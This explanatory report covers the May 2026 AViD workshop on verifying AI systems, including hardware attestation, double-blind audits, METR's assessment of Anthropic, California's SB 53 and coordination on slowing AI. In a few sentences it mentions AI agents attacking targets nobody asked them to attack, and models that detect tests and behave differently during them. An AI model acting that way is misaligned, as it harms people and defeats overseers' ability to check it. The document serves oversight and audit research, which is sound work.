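# The AViD Workshop of May 2026 on Verifying AI Systems

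## What was the AViD workshop?

The Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) was a one-day technical meeting in San Francisco on May 17, 2026. Two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted it, and over 100 researchers and engineers attended. They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system, from its training to its use by the public, without unrestricted access to the system or the machines it runs on.

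In this setting, verification means checking a claim about an AI system with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes the claim. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has some stated property. Verification can provide only part of that confidence, so other evidence is also needed.

FAR.AI does research on making advanced AI safe and holds frequent meetings. Its list of *Past Events* goes back to a gathering of 80 machine-learning researchers in San Francisco in February 2023. The Center for AI Safety combines research with public advocacy, and became widely known in 2023 for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy also had some part in AViD. Its logo appears beside those of FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety on the cover image of FAR.AI's May 31 recap, *AViD Workshop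 2026* (2026), although the text names only those two as hosts.

AViD took place on Sunday, May 17, the day before the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy opened at a San Francisco hotel, so security researchers travelling to the symposium could attend by arriving a day early. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has run the symposium since 1980. The symposium's official workshops were on May 21.

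FAR.AI set out its goals on the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026). It wanted people from machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security to share recent work, compare proposals in detail, including their assumptions about attackers, and find collaborators and funders. The programme had invited talks and short "lightning" talks by participants, then break-out discussions, posters, demonstrations and plenty of unstructured time. Many of the questions on the page are about attacks, including how to test a verification scheme against someone trying to fool it and how to keep the scheme from becoming a new way into the developer's systems.

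### A model tested in March

Suppose an auditor tested a model in March and found its risks acceptable. In June, the auditor wants to know whether the public is still using the same model. If the developer has changed it, the March results may no longer hold.

A model of this kind consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training produces the weights, and for the largest models it takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which happens every time it replies to a user. A developer can resume training after the audit and deploy the new weights under the old name, so the name doesn't show whether the model in use is the one that was audited.

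The auditor could compare the June weights with the March ones if the developer handed them over, but developers guard weights more closely than almost anything else they own, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The auditor could instead put the March questions to the June service and compare the answers. This takes little effort and may catch an accidental change, but a dishonest developer might recognise the auditor's questions and send them to the March model while giving everyone else a different one. Even when the developer is honest, the answers are hard to compare, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and seldom give the same long answer twice. One of the questions FAR.AI put to participants in advance was how far such outside testing can go against an opponent who adapts to it.

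In this field, the prover is the party that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Here the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. The roles depend on the claim, so they can swap. If the developer worries that the auditor's test might leak the model, the auditor becomes the prover for the claim that it won't.

What counts as good evidence depends on the threat model, which is a statement of who might cheat, what they control and what resources they have. If the auditor trusts the company and fears only that one employee has tampered with the June model, a log that the employee cannot alter might be enough. The same log is very weak evidence if the suspected cheat is a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart under a microscope.

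Vasisht Duddu's slides for the AViD talk *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* describe a threat model in which the verifier distrusts the prover's ordinary software, including the operating system. The verifier does trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and assumes that the secret keys the chip uses to sign its statements have not leaked. A government with a microscope might well extract those keys, so Duddu's scheme does not cover that case unless something else protects the chip.

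Once the parties and the threat are defined, the auditor still has to decide exactly what to ask, because three different claims are easy to confuse.

**Which model is running?** Duddu's slides describe two kinds of signed record that help answer the auditor's original question. A chip can sign a record that ties a model to a test and its scores, which Duddu calls a proof of evaluation. It can also sign a record that ties a model to one input and one output, called a proof of inference. Each record contains a hash of the model rather than the model itself. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. If the records for the March evaluation and a June answer contain the same hash, the auditor knows, without seeing the weights, that the tested model produced that answer.

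The knowledge covers only the answers that come with a proof and the parts of the system that went into the fingerprint. A developer might keep the weights but change the model's standing instructions, the documents it can search, or the filters that screen its replies. Any of these changes could make the June service behave differently from the one the auditor tested.

**How did the developer train it?** Even if the weights match, the March scores can mislead, for instance if the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence about the training data. For other purposes, the auditor might also want to know how much computing power the training took. Training was over by March, so the auditor depends on records that someone kept during training, and needs some reason to believe those records are complete.

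**What is the data centre doing?** This claim concerns the workload of a whole building of chips, such as training or inference. A developer could attach a sound proof to every answer its model gave while using half the building to train an undeclared successor. To rule this out, the verifier needs to account for all the chips, including any the owner hasn't disclosed. This seems the hardest of the three claims to verify, because no number of honest records can prove that the records are complete.

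According to FAR.AI, the first claim received considerable attention at the workshop. In its recap, FAR.AI says that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and is commercially useful, and it lists assurance about training as future research.

### Who spoke

FAR.AI listed eleven speakers on the event page, and the recap adds several more, some of whom led break-out discussions. The table lists the speakers whose topics are on record.

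| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Koen van der Veen | OpenMined | Audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its test private |
| Amean Asad | Confidential AI | Fitting very large models into hardware-protected computing |
| Vasisht Duddu | University of Waterloo | Signed statements from trusted chips about data, training, tests and answers |
| Bing-Jyue Chen | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Faster cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given answer |
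| Roy Rinberg | Harvard University | Checking answers by running the model again |
| Anjay Friedman | RAND | Secure logs of inputs and outputs for later checks (break-out) |
| Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp | MATS | Telling workloads apart by a chip's power use (break-out) |
| Adam Chlipala | MIT | Cheaper machine-checked proofs that software and hardware have no flaws |
| Quintus Kilbourn | Flashbots | Supply chains for security hardware, and open designs that outsiders can inspect |
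| Shahin Tajik | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | Detecting tampering through the physical properties of chips |

The event page lists Kulp's affiliation as RAND, a think tank, while the recap lists it as MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Pascal Berrang, of the University of Birmingham and Zeroth Research, was also among the eleven. The recap does not name Berrang, but it credits a Birmingham group and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab with discussing how cryptographic proofs might cover other properties of a model, such as the computing power used to train it.

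FAR.AI did not describe the talks of the other four listed speakers. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic works on attacks against machine-learning systems. Ari Juels is a computer scientist at Cornell Tech. Abbey Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of the leading AI companies. A month before AViD, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing AI developers as well as their models on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

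On its event page, FAR.AI describes AViD as a closed-door event under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. FAR.AI also put the press off the record. Yet two weeks after the event, it named the speakers, summarised their talks and announced that the full playlist was on YouTube. FAR.AI probably used the same arrangement as at its conference *Technical Innovations for AI Policy*, where both rules applied by default but speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record, with recordings for public release.

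If AViD worked the same way, anyone can watch the talks, but most of what people said in the break-out rooms and over coffee stays private. The public account of the day then comes from its hosts and speakers, who want the field to grow. That interest seems worth bearing in mind when FAR.AI writes that participants repeatedly described stronger assurance as becoming technically feasible, though FAR.AI acknowledges in the same passage that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale.

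### Earlier meetings

People had been meeting about these problems for some years. In April 2019, 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society, including Brundage, met in San Francisco for a workshop on trust in AI development. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) built on the workshop's ideas in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which made ten recommendations. While writing it, they narrowed the subject from trust in general to verifiable claims, by which they meant statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence and argument can make more or less likely.

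Two of their recommendations resemble AViD's later agenda. They recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, or at least agree on good practice for using secure hardware, and that one or more AI labs estimate in great detail the computing power used in a single project. Much of the rest was about people and institutions, including third-party audits, rewards for finding flaws and the sharing of incident reports. AViD's research questions are almost entirely about hardware, software and cryptography, which may reflect how much more technology there was to build on by 2026, or whom the hosts invited.

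Nine months before AViD, on August 13, 2025, FAR.AI held an evening event for security researchers on whether anyone can verify AI safety claims. It took place in Seattle on the first night of the USENIX Security Symposium. In the invitation, *FAR.AI Social*, FAR.AI expected 50 to 75 security and hardware specialists and suggested topics that came up again at AViD in San Francisco, including tamper-resistant chips and measurements of power use. The co-host and speaker was Aidan O'Gara, an Oxford doctoral student who also made grants for Longview Philanthropy, with a focus on academic research into hardware security relevant to AI risk. Longview's part in AViD was therefore most plausibly funding, though FAR.AI does not specify its role.

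The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a smaller meeting in Berkeley on a harder problem. About 40 people spent two days preparing verification for future international agreements on AI. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account by the participant Naci Cankaya, the group mostly agreed on a first version to build. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check the declarations using a separate cluster of computers from which very little information could leave, along with devices that could be added to an existing data centre. The design is for great powers that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar plan, which uses devices that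 tap network traffic and also needs no chip that both sides trust.

The Berkeley participants disagreed on whether a working verification system would change what governments do. Some thought it would remove the most common excuse for racing, that the other side would never stop. Others doubted that the possibility of verification would sway leaders who already see more to gain than to fear from faster AI. Kulp took part in both the Berkeley meeting and AViD, but the two started from different threat models. A tool that would satisfy a company's auditor in the AViD setting could be useless for the treaty that the Berkeley group had in mind.

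### Follow-up

Cankaya described the field as tiny and short of people and money. FAR.AI seems to have chosen the opportunities it announced in the recap with that shortage in mind. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, with applications due on June 8. CAISH, an AI safety group in Cambridge, England, was taking applications until June 7 for a week-long summer hackathon where participants could pitch to funders and to organisations that were hiring. Coefficient Giving, Chaver's employer, was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organisation in the field, with applications due on June 16. All three deadlines fell within 16 days of the recap, which favoured people who already had an idea when they left the workshop.

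Others were looking for plans or staff. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had a call for proposals that included AI verification and evaluation. It promised to publish the winning proposals, pay their authors $10,000 each and help them find funding and a team. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes of verification systems.

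## Who needs evidence about AI systems, and for which claims?

FAR.AI describes two sources of demand for evidence about AI systems in *AViD Workshop 2026*. Auditors want to check what AI companies say about their own systems. And if companies or governments agreed to slow AI development together, each would want to know that the others were keeping to the agreement.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a claim of each kind in the second half of 2026. In August, according to the consultant Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models,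 examined the first claim from inside the company. The public has little evidence for the second beyond Anthropic's word.

### What outside evaluators can see

Besides METR, FAR.AI's examples of outside evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, which studies whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. They typically get access to a model, sometimes before its release, set it tasks and record what it does. This can reveal a good deal about that model, but much less about how the developer trained it, which stronger models the company uses internally, or whether customers will get the same version. FAR.AI writes that evaluators often have a limited view of development and are short of resources.

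Some evaluators also read internal documents, on terms they agree with the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on a single source, Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR let participants withdraw without this being made public. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR disclosed these choices and explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. Still, readers cannot tell whether a company missing from such a report refused to take part or withdrew after seeing the draft.

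Close reading can be worthwhile even on these terms. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the survey was poor evidence regardless. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

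### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much deeper access to Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees over those eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR's list of the data it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

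METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out. METR relied on Anthropic's records and on what the staff said. It is not obvious what would have stopped Anthropic from giving METR doctored records if it had wanted to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis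 gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR also saw the basis for the August claim. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A technical proof might have shown that the 1.97 came from genuine data, but it would not have caught the problem with the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

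The public can retrace only some of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That seems a real loss, because a company has an obvious reason to overstate its safety work, and an outsider can at least measure computing power.

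Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason deserves some weight, because an audit prompted by worry about the speed of AI would do harm if it helped rivals go faster. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Part of the solution may be technical, because an auditor who never holds the model has less to leak. Koen van der Veen's talk at AViD was about audits of this kind.

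Another answer is to publish more evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions. Publication also exposes weak evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but was giving personal opinions.

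Cotra's larger worry is that an official-looking check of companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI could give false comfort. These claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine the people in charge of it. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the risks and produce new evidence. This objection seems right for a claim like "our model is safe", but it applies much less to "this is the model the auditor tested", which is already precise. The technical methods could also help the investigations Cotra wants by showing that the data a company hands over is genuine.

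### Auditing companies instead of models

METR's work at Anthropic partly examined the company itself, because testing a single model would not show how fast the next one is coming. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, wants it to become normal to examine companies as well as models. The institute opened publicly in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and some of the donors work at leading AI companies.

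*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with deep access to private information check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It recommends that audits cover information security, how the company makes decisions about safety, and models that only employees use, all of which an audit of released products alone could miss.

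The same paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level, from 1 to 4. The auditor's access and the scope of the audit both grow with the level:

- Level 1 gives limited assurance. It roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do some testing with restricted access. In the summary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the authors recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 is the next step. The auditor sees more and examines more of the company.
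- Level 3 goes further in both respects and leaves less to the company's word.
- Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement. It calls for continuous checks that hold up against deliberate deception.

Brundage calls deception the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. A developer could do something similar, and so, in principle, could a model that worked out it was being tested. METR's assessment of Anthropic probably belongs above Level 1, given how much METR saw, but it was far below Level 4 because Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests.

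Anthropic widened outsiders' access while that assessment was still under way. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

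### What California requires

These arrangements are voluntary. The best-known American law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require an audit. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and summarize for the state their assessments of risk from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

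An earlier draft of SB 53 required third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. The final act only requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind the act, on the tobacco industry. That example suggests that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, so someone independent has to check their claims.

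One argument against compulsory audits is that large companies can afford them and small ones cannot. A commentary in Lawfare notes that Amodei, too, has repeatedly urged legislators to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. SB 53's thresholds are a fairly good answer, since a start-up that adapts someone else's model will rarely reach them. They would work less well if a small company trained a dangerous model cheaply.

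In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the act by Scott Singer and colleagues. They describe the act as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say. The verification half is less developed. Singer and colleagues say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

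### Slowing down together

An auditor's report can be useful even if only one company agrees to an audit, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. The table shows invented numbers for their outcomes, with A's number first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

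If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Evidence can help if it lets the companies make a conditional agreement, in which each slows for as long as the other does. Suppose A cheats, and B detects it with probability *p* and goes back to racing. A then expects 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement gives A 3, so A does better by cheating only if *p* is below one third. On these numbers, even a mediocre detector is enough. But if B detects the cheating late, and A has gained enough of a lead to get 2.5 instead of 1, *p* has to be at least two thirds to deter A. A company that trusts a bad detector can also end up slowing alone, which is its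 worst outcome in the table.

Several AI leaders have described a different situation, in which they would prefer to slow down if the others did. FAR.AI quotes an OpenAI statement that coordinating a slowdown at "critical junctures" could help "solve technical alignment problems" or "give society enough time to adapt". According to FAR.AI, leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also said publicly that slowing down collectively would be preferable. In the table, this means swapping the 3s and 4s, so that slowing together is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. With these payoffs, A should slow whenever it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. The companies still need good enough reason to believe each other, but they no longer need a threat to keep them honest.

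A company's public statements are weak evidence that it will slow down, since a company that planned to race would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that a slower pace is needed because AI is increasingly able to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and Anthropic took it unilaterally.

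Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader best. Amodei partly answers the first complaint by calling for legislation in his November essay. The proposed law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, and pace the frontier more generally.

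In the same essay Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. That makes verification harder, because checking the pace of development requires measuring how fast AI is improving, whereas an inspector could check a pause by looking for large training runs that should not exist. After eleven weeks inside a cooperative company, METR could not rule out either 1.3 or 3 times the old rate of improvement. With errors that large, an agreement to go half as fast would be almost impossible to enforce. A limit on something countable, such as the computing power used in training, looks more practical, though it is less closely tied to danger.

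### How strong an adversary?

These claims call for different threat models. A careless vendor makes mistakes without planning to deceive anyone. A dishonest company deceives deliberately and controls its own software, records and buildings. A hostile state can also use intelligence agencies, specialised laboratories and its power to keep inspectors out.

| Who might mislead | Example of a claim | What the evidence must withstand |
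|---|---|---|
| Careless vendor | "Our customers get the version that the auditor tested." | Mislabelled versions, unrecorded changes, poor logs |
| Dishonest company | "We have not started training our next model." | Selective or forged records, behaviour that changes during tests, models hidden from the auditor |
| Hostile state | "No data centre on our territory is training a model above the agreed limit." | All of these, plus altered chips, stolen signing keys and secret data centres |

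A claim can move down the table as more comes to depend on it. A hospital that rents a model may only need protection against the vendor's mistakes. But if the vendor stood to lose a large contract by admitting that it had switched to a cheaper model, the hospital would need evidence that the vendor could not forge. Even an honest vendor's signature might not be enough for a defence ministry, because a foreign government might infiltrate its suppliers.

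## Can trusted hardware show which model is running?

At AViD, Vasisht Duddu described signed records that would let the auditor compare the March model with the June one. The records depend on confidential computing, which means running code in a hardware-protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter unnoticed.

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. Computing on encrypted data is possible in principle but still impractical for AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. An enclave is a compromise that decrypts data only inside the chip and encrypts whatever it stores in the memory outside.

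Besides keeping data hidden, the chip provides remote attestation to show an outsider what the machine is doing. The attestation is a signed statement of which software the chip has loaded, and the auditor can check the signature without visiting the site.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure for current Intel and AMD processors. In outline:

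1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
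3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware up to the application. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control.
4. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communication. The chip puts the hashes and the new public key into a report and signs it.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hashes with the values they ought to have. The report must also contain a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so that nobody can send an old report.
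6. If everything matches, the auditor opens an encrypted connection with the enclave's new key and sends the data.

Security chips commonly combine the measurements from the third step into a single running value. If the current value is *r* and the next layer is *L*, the new value is H(*r*, H(*L*)), where H is the hash function. Changing one byte of the operating system therefore changes the running value from that layer onward. Software that loads later can add measurements but cannot restore an earlier value, so a tampered layer cannot hide that it was loaded.

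The auditor still has to know what the hashes should be. Trask and colleagues propose publishing the source code and arranging the build so that everyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file. The auditor can compile it or leave that to others, since one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Intel and AMD keep the source code of their firmware secret, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers.

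### From the processor to the AI chip

These steps protect a computer's main processor, the CPU, but language models do most of their arithmetic on separate AI accelerators, usually GPUs. Someone who controls the machine could try to read the weights or the auditor's questions as they pass between the CPU and the accelerator, or use the accelerator's debugging features to copy its memory.

Some accelerators can run their own enclave, and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU that could. The accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, switches off its debugging features and produces its own attestation. Usually the CPU runs a second enclave, and the two exchange data through an encrypted buffer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter arrangement in which only the accelerator has the key and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. If the accelerator lacks these features,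 designers can try to extend the CPU's enclave to include it. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes TDX Connect, a secure channel that Intel is introducing from its enclaves to accelerators from any vendor.

Hardware support varies by chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang describes being surprised to learn at an October 2025 workshop that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet offer protection at the level of the accelerator. Leading developers increasingly run their models on several kinds of chip, so an auditor might be able to verify a model on Nvidia hardware while many customers get their answers from chips that cannot sign anything.

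### The model tested in March

Weights are large and secret, so the enclave normally loads them after it has started. An attestation of the software therefore identifies the weights only if the software hashes them as they load and includes the hash in a signed record. Otherwise the March and June reports could match even if the weights had changed.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the check to users, who receive an answer together with an attestation of which model produced it and whether that model complied with the audit. If something is wrong, they can send the attestation to a regulator. This is better than an occasional inspection because a developer cannot know which user will check.

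The signed record can cover more than the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). This would reveal a change to the system prompt, but not to a filter or document store outside the enclave.

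Developers also have reason to want such records, because an employee or intruder might tamper with a model after release. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

### Secrets on both sides

Unlike comparing hashes, the March test required confidential material from the auditor. If the auditor sends its questions to the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. Trask and colleagues interpret an analysis by Xu and colleagues (2024) as showing that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. To run the test on its own machines instead, the auditor would need the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*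 (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

At AViD, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, presented an audit in which both sides keep their secrets. *Double Blind Evals*, which Van der Veen worked on, explains the design.

An enclave on its own protects a customer from the company that owns the computer. In an AI audit, the developer and the auditor use the same computer and need protection from each other. This is easy if both can read all the code. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in a number. But in an audit, some of the code is also secret, because the developer's code may reveal how the model works and the auditor's code may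 reveal how the auditor scores the answers.

OpenMined's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list contains basic steps such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. The other side cannot read the hidden code but knows that the code cannot access the network.

To begin the audit, one side rents the machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both sides check the signed report. They can exchange a mock model and mock questions so that each can write code that works with the other's. The developer then sends the enclave its weights and the code that runs the model, while the auditor sends its questions and scoring code. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and the enclave runs nothing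 until both approve. It then releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

A dishonest auditor could leak pieces of the model through the result itself by writing scoring code that disguises them as scores. Limiting the size of the result helps, since a list of 1,000 passes and fails can carry at most 1,000 bits, a negligible part of a large model. Free-text answers can carry much more. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists the design of such output rules as an open question.

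### Two trials

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so no real secrets were at risk. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researchers did not try to hide the model's architecture.

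On August 27, three months after AViD, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation, using its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

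AVERI alone could decrypt the answers to its prompts, and its staff graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment. No score became public, so the trial is evidence about the method but gives the public no evidence about how safe Gemini is. The model was also an easy choice, since it was the fastest and cheapest of its family and had been generally available for over a year. The organisers' description of it as "frontier class" therefore seems generous.

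Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of the design. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact operating system from its source, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

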